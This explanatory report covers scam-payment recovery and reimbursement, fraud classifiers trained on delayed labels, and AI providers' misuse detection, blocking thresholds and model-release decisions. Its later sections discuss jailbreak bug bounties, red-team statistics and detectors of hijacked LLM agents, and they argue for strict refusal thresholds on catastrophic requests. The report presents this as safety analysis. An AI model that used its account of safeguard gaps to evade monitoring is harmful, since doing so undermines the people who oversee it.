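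Full recovery is optimistic, since it depends on some of the mules leaving money in their accounts. Under the new rules, victims can get money back within 11 days of disputing a payment, according to Correio Braziliense (2026), a Brazilian newspaper. Banks' apps have had a dispute button since October 2025 so that customers can start the process sooner. The 9.3 percent figure predates the new version, so it doesn't measure how well the tracing works.

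In the United States, victims can ask their bank to recall a payment, and the FBI's Recovery Asset Team can ask the receiving bank to freeze the money. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* explains that the team passes on the details of cases that meet its criteria. If the team learns that the money has moved to another account (a "second hop"), it requests a freeze there too. In the Missouri case, the bank froze the homebuyer's money, and the team learned that other victims had paid into the same account.

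The team started this process in 3,900 cases in 2025. Criminals had tried to take $1.16 billion in those cases, and banks froze $679 million of it, or 58 percent. The frozen money equals only about 3 percent of the $20.9 billion in reported losses that AARP's *New FBI Report* cites for that year.

### Britain's reimbursement rule

Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to reimburse most people who are tricked into authorising a payment, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. Victims should normally get their money within five business days, though the sending firm may deduct up to £100. The sending firm can refuse customers who did not take enough care, unless a vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves. The rule does not cover international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or ordinary disputes with a seller.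 The UK was still the only country with such a requirement in mid-2026, according to Seers, a Reuters journalist.

Reimbursement compensates victims, but the criminal usually keeps the money and the banks bear the loss. In the first year, sending firms recovered 16 percent of the value of reimbursable claims, and recovered nothing in 72 percent of claims. Victims received about £88 for every £100 of these claims, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026), and at most £16 of that came from the criminals' accounts.

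| Measure | Result | Out of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered, Brazil, 2025 | 9.3% | Value of disputed Pix payments | Banco Central do Brasil |
| Recovered, UK, first year | 16% | Value of reimbursable claims | Frontier Economics |
| Frozen, US, 2025 | 58% | Attempted theft in 3,900 selected cases | FBI |
| Reimbursed, UK, October 2024 to March 2026 | 88% | Value of reimbursable claims | PSR |
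| Reimbursed, UK, after the rule | 65% | Confirmed domestic scam losses on the main instant payment system | Frontier Economics |
| Returned by banks, UK, 2025 | 61% | All authorised scam losses | Seers |

The three British reimbursement rates differ mainly because of what they leave out. The regulator's 88 percent excludes claims that firms rejected or found to be outside the rule, which made up nearly a third of the total (301,500 of about 438,300 claims were reimbursable). The 65 percent is better for judging how reimbursement changed under the rule, because Frontier Economics calculated a comparable figure of 54 percent for the period before it.

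### Did the rule reduce scams?

Frontier Economics estimates that the value of domestic scams was 21 percent lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Losses fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million sent. Scam payments also fell, from about 39,600 to 34,700 a month, but rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly because of small scams.

UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported a 19 percent rise in authorised scam losses for 2025, which seems to contradict these results. UK Finance counts scams when a bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts them when they happen. Investment scams may take 18 months on average to be reported, so the 2025 total includes many that began before the rule. Frontier Economics avoids this problem by comparing only scams reported within six months, but this means it cannot tell whether longer-running scams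 declined. UK Finance objects that figures based on the date of payment are incomplete because they leave out scams reported later.

It is also hard to show that the rule caused the fall, because it applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group. Scam money received, relative to payments, fell by 52 to 94 percent at the five firms where it had been highest, and by at most 23 percent at the five where it had been lowest. Frontier Economics takes this as a sign that the rule worked, since the worst firms had the most to pay. But firms with unusually bad figures in one period often improve in the next anyway.

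Interviews with the firms are more persuasive. One firm that had not joined an earlier voluntary reimbursement code called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" in its controls. It added detection models, payment holds and checks on incoming money, and its losses were about half what it had forecast.

Some criminals probably switched to payments that the rule does not cover. Losses from international scams on personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges grew from roughly £59 million to £153 million, but that growth began before the rule. Which? (2026), a consumer group, also points to a sharp rise in scams between accounts at the same bank, which the rule does not cover.

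Firms spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, less than the £73 million fall in scams. But if the rule caused the whole increase in international scams, the net result would range from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain, even after allowing for scams that victims have not yet reported. Frontier Economics still thinks the rule was worthwhile because scams would probably have grown without it.

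### Who has a reason to prevent scams?

Britain's experience suggests that when banks can rarely recover stolen money, how much effort they put into prevention depends on who bears the loss. Transfers were already hard to recall before October 2024, but receiving firms generally paid nothing when criminals collected money through their customers' accounts. The worst firms took in 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their payments, as the best. Once receiving firms owed half of each reimbursement, firms of all kinds strengthened their checks on incoming payments.

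The rule made less difference to sending firms that had joined the voluntary code. These firms reimbursed 68 percent of their customers' losses in 2023, compared with 17 percent for most other firms, so they already had a financial reason to prevent scams. They told Frontier Economics that the rule had sped up their plans rather than changed them.

Most of the new effort went into prevention. Detection and prevention account for £31 million to £42 million of the extra annual costs, and firms reported fewer measures to stop money from moving on after it arrived. Brazil's central bank, by contrast, responded to its low recovery rate by building a better way to trace money. Poor recovery can therefore lead to more work on recovery as well as prevention.

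In the European Economic Area, where customers bear most of the losses from fraudulent transfers, a bank saves less by stopping a scam than a British bank does. British banks complain about a similar lack of incentive at social media and telecoms companies, where most scams begin. These companies do not share the cost of reimbursing victims, so the UK's reimbursement rule gives them no direct reason to remove scammers' advertisements and messages. In its *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, UK Finance acknowledges that the rule has helped victims but argues that reimbursement is not stopping the fraud.

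### Are reimbursed customers less careful?

So far there is little sign that customers under the British rule take more risks because someone else pays for their mistakes, a common objection to reimbursement. Firms rejected about 3 percent of claims because the customer had been careless, and 2 percent in the first quarter of 2026. False claims from people who had not been scammed made up 0.5 percent of claims by value. The rule's £100 deduction and requirement to take care are meant to discourage customers from taking more risks.

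These figures are weak evidence of how customers behaved, though, because they measure only what firms could establish. Firms said the carelessness exception was hard to use even when they doubted a customer. One firm used it to reject more than a quarter of its claims, while others never used it. A few also suspected that false claims had increased but could not prove it.

Low awareness is a better reason to think that the rule has not yet made people careless. In a January 2025 survey, only 24 percent of consumers knew about it, so most cannot have been relying on a refund. This could change as the rule becomes better known, but customers would still have reasons to be careful, since 85 percent of scam victims report long-term effects and a refund does not remove the distress or shame.

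The regulator planned to begin a formal consultation on its scam policies in December 2026, according to the PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

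## Learning to detect misuse when confirmation comes late or never

When a bank cannot recall a payment, it has to detect fraud before the money leaves. Banks do this with classifiers trained on past payments labelled as fraudulent or genuine. Those labels can take weeks to arrive, and some never do. AI providers have a worse version of this problem, because hardly anyone tells them when a user has caused harm.

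### Fast and slow labels

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes how a payment company gets its labels. The company first uses fixed rules to refuse plainly suspicious payments. A classifier then scores the payments that went through by comparing each one with the cardholder's habits, and the riskiest are sent to investigators. The investigators phone the cardholders to ask whether they made the payments, and block the card if the cardholder did not. The company can retrain the classifier on these labels at the end of the same day.

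Investigators have time for only a few cases. In the experiments by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015), they check 100 cards a day. The company's 2013 data averaged about 160,000 payments a day, of which about 300 were fraudulent.

The labels for all other payments depend on the cardholders. If a cardholder disputes a payment, the company labels it as fraud. If the cardholder doesn't complain within a set period, such as a month, the company assumes that the payment was genuine. Most labels are therefore based only on the absence of a complaint, and some are wrong because a cardholder overlooked a charge.

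The two kinds of label also describe different payments. The investigators' verdicts are recent and cover only payments that already looked suspicious, so a large share of those payments are fraudulent. The slow labels cover nearly all payments, but in the experiments they are at least a week old, and only about 0.2 percent of them indicate fraud.

### One model for each kind of label

If a company pools all its labels to train one classifier, the verdicts will have little influence on it. In the 2015 experiments, a week of verdicts covered 700 payments, compared with more than two million slow labels.

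Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead train one model on the verdicts and another on the slow labels. Each model estimates the probability that a new payment is fraudulent, and a weighted sum combines the two:

combined score = *a* × verdict model's score + (1 − *a*) × slow-label model's score

They set *a* to 0.5, so a payment that scores 0.9 on the verdict model and 0.5 on the slow-label model gets a combined score of 0.7. Because investigators see only the payments with the highest combined scores, a payment usually needs a high score from both models to reach them. The researchers also tried choosing the best weight for each day in hindsight, but those weights averaged 0.52 and barely improved the results.

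They tested the method on more than 75 million online purchases by European cardholders. The table gives the results for 2014–15 under the assumption that slow labels arrive after exactly one week.

| Labels used for training | Alerted payments that were fraudulent | Checked cards that were defrauded | Chance that a fraud scores higher than a genuine payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds, in separate models | 77% | 37% | 94% |
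| Verdicts only | 73% | 32% | 87% |
| Correct labels for every payment, with no delay (hypothetical) | 63% | 30% | 96% |
| Both kinds, pooled in one model | 61% | 25% | 91% |
| Slow labels only | 57% | 25% | 94% |

Keeping the labels apart raised the precision of the alerts from 61 to 77 percent. More surprisingly, the verdict model produced more precise alerts than a hypothetical model trained on prompt, correct labels for every payment. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues think this is because the verdict model trains on the same sort of risky payments it later judges. It was the worst of the five models at ranking payments in general, so it is useful for choosing which cards to check next but poor for other purposes.

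### How long confirmation takes

The verification delay is the time between a payment and reliable knowledge of whether it was fraudulent. In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) measured part of this delay on a company's live system, using payments from early 2017. The company had blocked only 1 percent of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30 percent within a day, and most of the rest within a week to ten days.

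Meanwhile, more than 90 percent of the cards had at least one further payment within a day of the first fraud, and about 70 percent had at least three. Some of these payments were the cardholder's own, but many followed so quickly that the thief was probably using the card as often as possible before the bank noticed.

Nguyen and colleagues used these later payments as evidence about the earlier ones. A purchase abroad looks suspicious by itself, but less so when the next few purchases are in the same country. They compared a model that was given a payment and the four before it with one that was given the payment, the two before it and the two after it. The second model scored 0.38, compared with 0.34 for the first, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. For the first fraud on each card, it scored 0.22, compared with 0.14.

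This method cannot stop the payment in question because it has to wait for two more payments. It is still worth using because the bank can block the card, limit further losses and often recover some of the money.

Judging the classifier takes longer than judging one payment, because the company has to wait for nearly all the disputes to arrive. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that payment companies commonly use windows of 120 days or more. A companion paper, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026), puts the wait for fraud labels at 30 to 180 days and mentions a 120-day window at the payment company Stripe. Neither paper explains the 120-day figure, but it matches the time issuers have to charge back the most common type of Mastercard fraud. After that, few new disputes can change the count.

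### Fraud changes during the wait

After 120 days, a company knows how well its classifier worked four months ago. By then, customers and criminals may be behaving differently. In the 2013 data, alerts became much less precise in December, which the researchers attribute to Christmas shopping.

To test how the methods handled sudden changes, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues ten times joined payments from two separate months as if they were consecutive. After the change, the share of checked cards that were defrauded fell by 12.5 percent for the slow-label model and by 7.7 percent for the combined method.

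Frequent retraining helps little if the labels are old. When slow labels took 15 days to arrive, a model that the researchers never updated found 23 defrauded cards per 100 checks in the 2014–15 data. Daily retraining on slow labels raised this to only 24. Adding a separate model trained on the investigators' verdicts raised it to 38.

A company can also mistake a change in the amount of fraud for a fault in its classifier. If fraud becomes rarer, a larger share of alerts will be false even if the classifier works as well as before. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, simulated this with a detector whose accuracy they held constant. When the share of positive cases fell from 50 to 5 percent, the detector's F1 score, an average of precision and recall, dropped from 0.85 to 0.36. Recall and specificity (the share of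 legitimate cases that the detector does not flag) hardly changed, so they are better than F1 for checking whether a detector has got worse.

Some companies look for changes without waiting for labels by monitoring the amounts, places and risk scores of incoming payments. In Solozobov's tests on about 590,000 online payments, this monitoring detected every change that altered how the payments looked. It missed changes in which payments looked the same but more of them were fraudulent. Solozobov created those changes by altering only the labels, so the monitoring could not have detected them. The limitation still matters in practice because a criminal who copies an honest customer's habits is trying to produce this kind of change.

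### Selective labels

When a company blocks a payment, waiting does not reveal whether the payment was fraudulent, because no money moves, no charge appears on a statement, and nobody disputes it. Unless somebody asks the cardholder, stopping a thief and mistakenly stopping the cardholder look the same in the company's records.

Such labels are selective, meaning that the company's own decisions determine which outcomes it sees. Lenders have the same problem because they never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

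Selective labels can keep a bad rule in place for years. Suppose an issuer blocks every night-time purchase above $500 from a certain country. A year later it has no disputes over such purchases, but that would be true whether the rule had stopped a lot of fraud or none. A new classifier trained on the year's completed payments couldn't learn which is the case, because it would have no examples of the blocked purchases.

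Statisticians often correct for an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of cases it underrepresents. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried this on the investigators' verdicts, the precision of the alerts fell from 73 to 68 percent in the 2014–15 data and from 73 to 59 percent in the 2013 data. Investigators check the payments most likely to be fraudulent, so the correction gives the least weight to the cases that matter most. The correction worked when the researchers drew the sample at random from payments above €500, because the selection then depended on the amount and not on whether the payment was fraudulent.

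Prati and de Faria estimate the missing labels instead. If a payment has a 30 percent chance of being fraudulent, their method counts it as 0.3 of a fraud until the real label arrives. The probabilities come from the classifier and are adjusted using the labels that have already arrived. In tests on real data with partly simulated delays and missing labels, the method restored accurate estimates of recall in some cases but only partly corrected precision and specificity. It also worked less well when fraud took longer to confirm than honest use. A company that never checks any of the cases it flags cannot test the estimates for them.

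### Random audits

A random audit solves this problem by making selection independent of the risk score. The company picks some payments at random and finds out whether each was legitimate.

Suppose an issuer's rule blocks 10,000 online payments a month, averaging $40 each. The issuer lets a random 100 of them through and waits for disputes. If cardholders dispute 30, the rule is right about 30 percent of the time, or between 22 and 40 percent allowing for chance, so it blocks around 7,000 honest payments a month. The test lets through about $1,200 in fraud, which the cardholders can get back. The issuer can exclude large payments from the test, or phone cardholders instead of releasing any payments.

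Random checks are an inefficient way to catch criminals. If 0.2 percent of payments are fraudulent, 100 random checks a day will find one fraud every five days on average. In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018) conclude that choosing all checks at random is impractical for any working system. They studied ways of using most checks on the riskiest payments and a few to explore the rest.

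*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) uses random audits to decide when a classifier may approve payments without human review. Deng simulated the audits on public data with known labels. In one example, auditors had checked 6,643 online purchases with low risk scores and found 85 frauds, a rate of 1.28 percent. After allowing for chance, Deng put the true rate at no more than 1.91 percent, just below the chosen limit of 2 percent. The system could therefore automatically approve 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments. Staff would review the other 490 and audit 308 of the approved ones. According to the known labels, 1.48 percent of the approved payments were fraudulent.

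More auditing reduces the total work only up to a point. When staff audited 5 percent of payments, they reviewed 27.0 percent of all payments in total, because the evidence from so few audits justified less automation. The total fell to 23.2 percent when they audited 10 percent, but rose to 37.6 percent when they audited 30 percent because the audits themselves took so much time.

The audits in Deng's example were on average 15 days old, so they could show only what the fraud rate had been. Deng proves that no method can guarantee today's rate without an assumption about how fast fraud changes. Whatever the old audits found, it remains logically possible that all of today's approved payments are fraudulent, or that none are. With no allowance for change, the system could handle 84 percent of these purchases automatically. When it allowed for the fraud rate rising by 0.05 percentage points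 a day, it could handle only 5 percent.

### Why a provider cannot release dangerous answers as a test

An AI provider could run the same experiment on some of its milder restrictions. If it suspects that a filter blocks too much violent fiction, it can let through a random sample of the requests the filter would have blocked and read the results, since a few unpleasant stories would do little damage.

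A card issuer can release 100 doubtful payments to learn which are fraudulent, because it knows the most it can lose and can refund the victims. An AI provider cannot do the same with requests for help in making a pathogen, since the harm has no such limit and a single answer might contribute to thousands of deaths. The provider would also learn very little, because it would not see what users did with the answers and would receive nothing like the cardholder disputes that tell an issuer which payments were fraudulent.

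Some random audits are still safe. Experts can read a random sample of blocked requests, without answering them, to see how often the filter stops questions that look legitimate. They can also read a random sample of requests the model has already answered, which intrudes on users' privacy but releases no new information. Both audits provide an expert's opinion of the text but don't establish what the user intended or did.

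### When nobody reports the misuse

Most defrauded cardholders complain, so a card company can treat the absence of a complaint as evidence that a charge was legitimate. An AI provider can infer almost nothing from the absence of a report, because neither the user nor the victim is likely to report the misuse. The harm may be discovered only by police or a hospital, with no link to the conversation, or it may never be discovered.

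If the provider labelled every unreported exchange as honest, misuse that its safeguards had missed would enter the training data as examples of acceptable requests. The next version of the classifier would then be more likely to miss similar misuse.

Misuse is also rare, so reviewing requests at random finds few examples. Prati and de Faria give a formula for how many cases a company must collect before it can expect to have a confirmed example of a rare kind. Suppose that 10 requests in a million are malicious, as in the earlier example, and that experts read a random 1 percent of all requests. The provider would need about 30 million requests for a 95 percent chance that the experts had read even one malicious request. If only one request in a billion could lead to a catastrophe, the provider would need about 300 billion requests for the same chance of the experts reading one. In both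 cases, the experts would also have to recognise the request as misuse.

If a provider read the most suspicious requests first, as card fraud investigators do, it would find more misuse, but it would learn mainly about the kinds its classifier already detects. For catastrophes, a provider can't wait for enough real cases to train on, because even one would be unacceptable.

### Substitute labels

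Providers therefore need labels that do not depend on real harm. Experts can supply them by reading each request and judging whether an answer would help someone cause harm. These labels arrive quickly, and providers can use them to measure how closely a classifier agrees with the experts. But a biologist who reads a question about a virus has no one to ask about the sender's intent, whereas a card fraud investigator can phone someone who knows whether a payment was genuine. So the same question gets the same label whether it came from a vaccine researcher or a terrorist. Providers can get some idea of how far to trust the labels by having two experts label each request separately and measuring how often they disagree.

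A red team attacks a provider's model at the provider's request, so every attempt in its data is known to be misuse. The results show how many of these attacks the safeguards stop, but not how often real users try them. The number stopped also depends on how skilled the team is and how much time it has. A classifier trained only on such attacks might have the same weakness as the verdict model above, which judged suspicious payments well and ordinary ones badly.

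The provider can correct for this by adding ordinary requests, which are easy to label. Carcillo and colleagues describe a method that labels randomly chosen payments as genuine without checking them, because so few payments are fraudulent. If 10 requests in a million are malicious, labeling randomly chosen requests as harmless would mislabel only one in 100,000.

Bug bounties pay outsiders who find jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer despite its safeguards. They attract people with ideas the provider's own testers did not have, and each valid report is a confirmed failure that the provider can repair and train on. A lack of reports may mean that the safeguards are strong, that the reward is too small, or that someone found a jailbreak and preferred to use it. The provider learns more from a bounty if it records all the participants' attempts, because it then knows how many failed.

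Finally, a provider can rescan its stored logs when it learns of a new kind of attack or builds a better classifier. It can then use an account's later requests to interpret an ambiguous earlier one, much as Nguyen and colleagues used later payments to judge earlier ones. Of the four substitutes, only rescanning finds misuse by actual users that the provider missed at the time. It measures only the misuse that the old classifier missed and the new one detects, not what both miss. The users it identifies have already received their answers, and it can cover only the period for which logs are kept, which is 30 days under Anthropic's retention rule.

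### What zero failures can prove

Suppose a red team makes 100 attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be above zero, since the team may have been unlucky. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance exactly 5 percent:

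*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. After 100 failed attempts, the success rate could be as high as about 3 percent.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Successes this would allow in a million such attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

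The same bound applies to random audits. If experts read 3,000 randomly chosen exchanges and find no misuse, up to 1,000 exchanges in a million could still be misuse. That is 100 times the rate in the example of 10 malicious requests per million, so the audit could not show whether misuse was as common as in that example.

The bound is even less reassuring when attackers can keep trying. If the success rate is at the upper limit, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is 5 percent, so someone who makes as many attempts as the red team did would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. For a jailbreak that yields dangerous information, one success may be all the attacker needs. The provider also has to make repeated attempts difficult, or run far more tests than any attacker could.

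The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. A hundred rewordings of one trick are closer to a single test than to a hundred. Prati and de Faria simulated events that made up about 8 percent of cases but came in bursts, and about 58 percent of 60-case windows contained no events. If the events had been independent, fewer than 1 percent of windows would have contained none. An auditor who looked only at a quiet period would conclude that the events were much rarer than they are.

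Testing many versions and reporting the best one also weakens the bound. Deng's example covers 40 possible thresholds for each of two decisions and allows for repeated checks over time. With the same 5 percent risk of error spread over all of these, the bound after *n* audits with no errors is nearly 8/*n* in the first period and grows in later ones.

Finally, the bound covers only attempts like those in the test, on the system as it was at the time. Real attackers use whichever method works, including methods no tester has thought of. If the provider changes the model or its safeguards, the earlier results are no longer direct evidence about the new system, and the provider has to test it again.

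## When to block and when to rely on a later remedy

A classifier can estimate how likely a payment or request is to be misuse, but the company has to decide how high the estimate must be before it blocks. A company that can repair most of the damage later can let more doubtful cases through, though how many more depends on the size of the loss. When the loss is very large, the prospect of repair makes little difference.

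### The blocking rule

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general principle of choosing the decision with the lowest expected loss, calculated from the probability of each outcome. Probabl's *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics*, a tutorial from a software company, applies this to card payments, which an issuer must accept or reject before it knows whether they are fraudulent.

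A simple version of the rule needs five quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the request is misuse.
- *L* is the loss if it is misuse and the company lets it through.
- *B* is the cost of blocking a legitimate user.
- *d* is the chance that the company detects the misuse in time to recover something.
- *r* is the share of the loss it then recovers.

Blocking costs *B* if the user is legitimate, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*B*. Letting the request through causes the loss *L* with probability *p*. On average the company recovers a share *dr* of that loss, which leaves an expected cost of *pL*(1 − *dr*). The company should block when letting the request through would cost more than blocking it:

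*pL*(1 − *dr*) > (1 − *p*)*B*

Solving for *p* gives the threshold above which it should block:

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*(1 − *dr*))

Suppose wrongly declining a customer costs $5, a fraudulent payment costs $100, and *d* and *r* are both 0.9. The issuer recovers 81 percent of fraud losses on average, so each missed fraud costs it $19. The threshold for blocking is 5/24, or about 21 percent. If the issuer can recover nothing, the threshold falls to 5/105, or about 4.8 percent. The issuer should therefore allow a payment with a 15 percent chance of being fraudulent in the first case but block it in the second.

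Because the rule multiplies *d* by *r*, a generous refund procedure does little good if nobody notices the misuse. If *r* is zero, better detection does not change the threshold, so an AI provider that cannot recall a dangerous answer cannot use careful log review to justify a more lenient filter. The review may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as stopping the same user's next request.

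### Severity and irreversibility

Now suppose that one misuse costs $10 million instead of $100, while a wrong block still costs $5. The table shows the probability of misuse above which the company should block.

| Loss from one misuse | *d* = *r* = 0.9 | No recovery |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 21% | 4.8% |
| $10 million | 0.00026% | 0.00005% |

Losing the chance of recovery lowers the threshold for blocking by a factor of four or five, while raising the loss to $10 million lowers it by a factor of at least about 80,000. So a provider that refuses a question about a pathogen on slight suspicion is responding mainly to the size of the possible harm. It should be almost as strict even if someone could later repair four-fifths of the damage.

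Irreversibility matters more when recovery would otherwise be nearly complete. If a company normally recovers 99.9 percent of a $10 million loss, its threshold for blocking is 0.05 percent. If it could recover nothing, the threshold would be a thousand times lower. Few remedies for misuse work that well, as the recovery rates for bank transfers showed.

The $10 million is an expected loss, and the worst possible outcome may be far larger. If a malicious user who gets an answer has a one in 10,000 chance of using it to cause $100 billion in damage, *L* is $10 million. A provider that set *L* to the full $100 billion would have to block any request with more than a one in 20 billion chance of being misuse, which in practice is nearly every request on the subject.

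### Whose loss counts?

The value of *r* depends on whose losses the company includes. In the earlier example of the stolen card and the $100 headphones, a cardholder who notices in time gets all his money back, so his *r* is 1. The issuer's *r* is also 1 if it can charge the payment back to the shop. If we ignore whatever the headphones are worth to the thief, *r* is 0 for society, because the refund only moves the loss from one party to another.

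With *d* at 0.9 and *B* at $5, the issuer's threshold for blocking is 33 percent, while society's is 4.8 percent. If a payment has a 15 percent chance of being fraudulent, approving it costs the issuer $1.50 on average and blocking it costs $4.25, so the issuer approves. But approval costs the cardholder, the issuer and the shop together an average of $15. An issuer that had to bear the whole fraud loss would have a reason to refuse the payment.

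An AI provider may be even less exposed, because most of the harm falls on strangers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of AI release decisions that includes the share of the harm a laboratory treats as its own. If a provider counts only a thousandth of a $10 million loss, it will behave as if *L* were $10,000 and set its threshold at 0.05 percent, a thousand times too high. Legal liability can increase the share it counts.

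### When nearly every flag is wrong

The rule depends on the probability that a request is misuse, which can be low even when a good classifier flags it. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in a million is misuse, and that a classifier catches 95 percent of misuse and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of legitimate requests. In a million requests, it flags about 1,000 legitimate ones and catches 0.95 malicious ones on average. Blocking every flagged request would therefore stop about 1,050 legitimate requests for each malicious one, and a flagged request has only a 0.095 percent chance of being misuse.

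Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, gives a general formula for this, which he applies to tools that predict whether US defendants will commit violent crimes before trial. It uses the likelihood ratio (*LR*), which is how many times more likely a tool is to flag a true case than a false one. If π is the base rate, meaning the share of all cases that are true ones, then

precision = 1 / (1 + (1 − π) / (π × *LR*))

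For flags to be right at least half the time, the likelihood ratio must be at least (1 − π)/π. This minimum is 99 when one case in a hundred is misuse, and 999,999 when one in a million is. The classifier in the example has a ratio of 950. To reach 999,999 while still catching 95 percent of misuse, it could wrongly flag only about one legitimate request in a million. Pollanen also proves that rescaling a tool's scores does not help, because the tool still ranks the cases in the same order. A provider that wants more accurate flags needs better evidence about the request or the user.

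Even so, flags that are nearly always wrong can be worth acting on. Blocking 1,050 legitimate users to stop one misuse, at $5 each, costs about $5,300. If nobody can recover the loss, the provider should act on the flags only when one misuse would cost more than that. It should therefore act to prevent a $10 million loss but not a $100 one.

If a misuse would cause $10 million of harm, the classifier's main benefit is that it lets the provider serve people. Before any check, the average request has a 0.0001 percent chance of being misuse, which is twice the threshold. Without a classifier, answering each request would cause $10 of expected harm, while refusing it would cost $5, so the provider would do better to refuse them all. The expected harm falls to about 50 cents for a request the classifier has cleared, so the provider can answer 99.9 percent of the requests it would otherwise refuse.

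A provider can also improve precision by checking only where misuse is likely. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests limiting checks for AI-assisted impersonation to important moments, such as large transfers, because this raises the share of attacks among the cases checked.

Suppose all the misuse in the earlier example concerns biology, which makes up 1 percent of requests. If the provider runs its classifier only on biology requests, it will block about 10 legitimate requests for each misuse request it catches, instead of 1,050.

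That calculation is probably too optimistic, because legitimate biology questions look more like misuse than recipes do. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured this effect in detectors of AI agents under an attacker's control. One detector wrongly flagged 12 percent of ordinary harmless sessions and 39 percent of harmless sessions that resembled attacks. It ranked an attack above a harmless session 88 percent of the time, but when 2 percent of sessions were attacks, it produced about 12 false alerts for each true one.

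### Option value

The blocking rule treats both refusing and answering as final, but a refusal is often easier to change. A provider can answer a refused request a week later, but it cannot take back an answer. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, analysed this kind of asymmetry in decisions about land. They found that keeping a choice open has a value of its own when people will learn more later.

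Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. The owner of a tract of land can develop it now, which is irreversible, or preserve it and choose again in the second period. By then he will know how much the land is worth in each state. Let *D* be the second-period benefit if the land is developed and *W* the benefit if it is still wild. An owner who waits can choose the better one once he knows both, so on average he gets E[max(*D*, *W*)]. An analyst who ignores the chance to learn would choose whichever looks better on average today, and expect only max(E[*D*], E[*W*]). The option value is the difference:

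option value = E[max(*D*, *W*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*W*])

Option value can never be negative, because an owner who learns more can still make the choice he would have made without the information. It also does not depend on risk aversion. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are neutral about risk. His example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

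### Releasing a model now or later

Suppose a provider is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. Once people have copied the weights, the provider cannot recall them. Publication would bring $20 million in benefits in the first year and $100 million after that. There is a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous, in which case misuse after the first year would cost $500 million. A year of testing would show whether the model is dangerous.

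The provider could also host the model on its own servers for the first year. Suppose this brings the same benefits, but users of a dangerous model would do $100 million of harm before the provider withdrew it.

| Choice | Model is safe (90%) | Model is dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never publish | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Publish now | $120 million | −$380 million | $70 million |
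| Wait a year, then decide | $100 million | $0 | $90 million |
| Host for a year, then decide | $120 million | −$80 million | $100 million |

Waiting a year to decide is worth $20 million more than publishing now, but a provider that compares only "publish now" with "never publish" will publish. From the second year on, an informed choice is worth $90 million and an uninformed one $50 million, so the option to wait is worth $40 million, and waiting costs $20 million in first-year benefits. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) reaches the same rule for business investment, which is that a firm should commit only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information.

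The value of waiting depends on how good the tests are. If they identify only half of dangerous models, waiting is worth $70 million, the same as publishing now. If they reveal nothing, waiting is worth $50 million, and the provider has given up a year's benefits.

Hosting has the highest value in this example because the provider can withdraw the model. The $100 million is the harm users do with the answers they received before then. If that harm exceeded $200 million, waiting would be better.

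The practical importance of option value is less certain. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, describes a 2002 study of tropical forests in Costa Rica. The study found that the chance to learn more justified additional conservation, but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuation of the forests right. The OECD found too few other studies to tell whether this holds generally. Under the blocking rule, the size of the loss also usually matters more than whether anyone can reverse it.

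### When waiting is worth less

Waiting has no option value unless the provider learns something or improves the product in the meantime. If a provider holds a doubtful request for expert review, but the text does not reveal the user's intent, the delay achieves nothing and wastes honest users' time. Proof of where the user works might help more than a second reading. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* says that delaying an action can also reduce its benefits or miss the period in which it would have worked. It also treats reversibility as a matter of degree.

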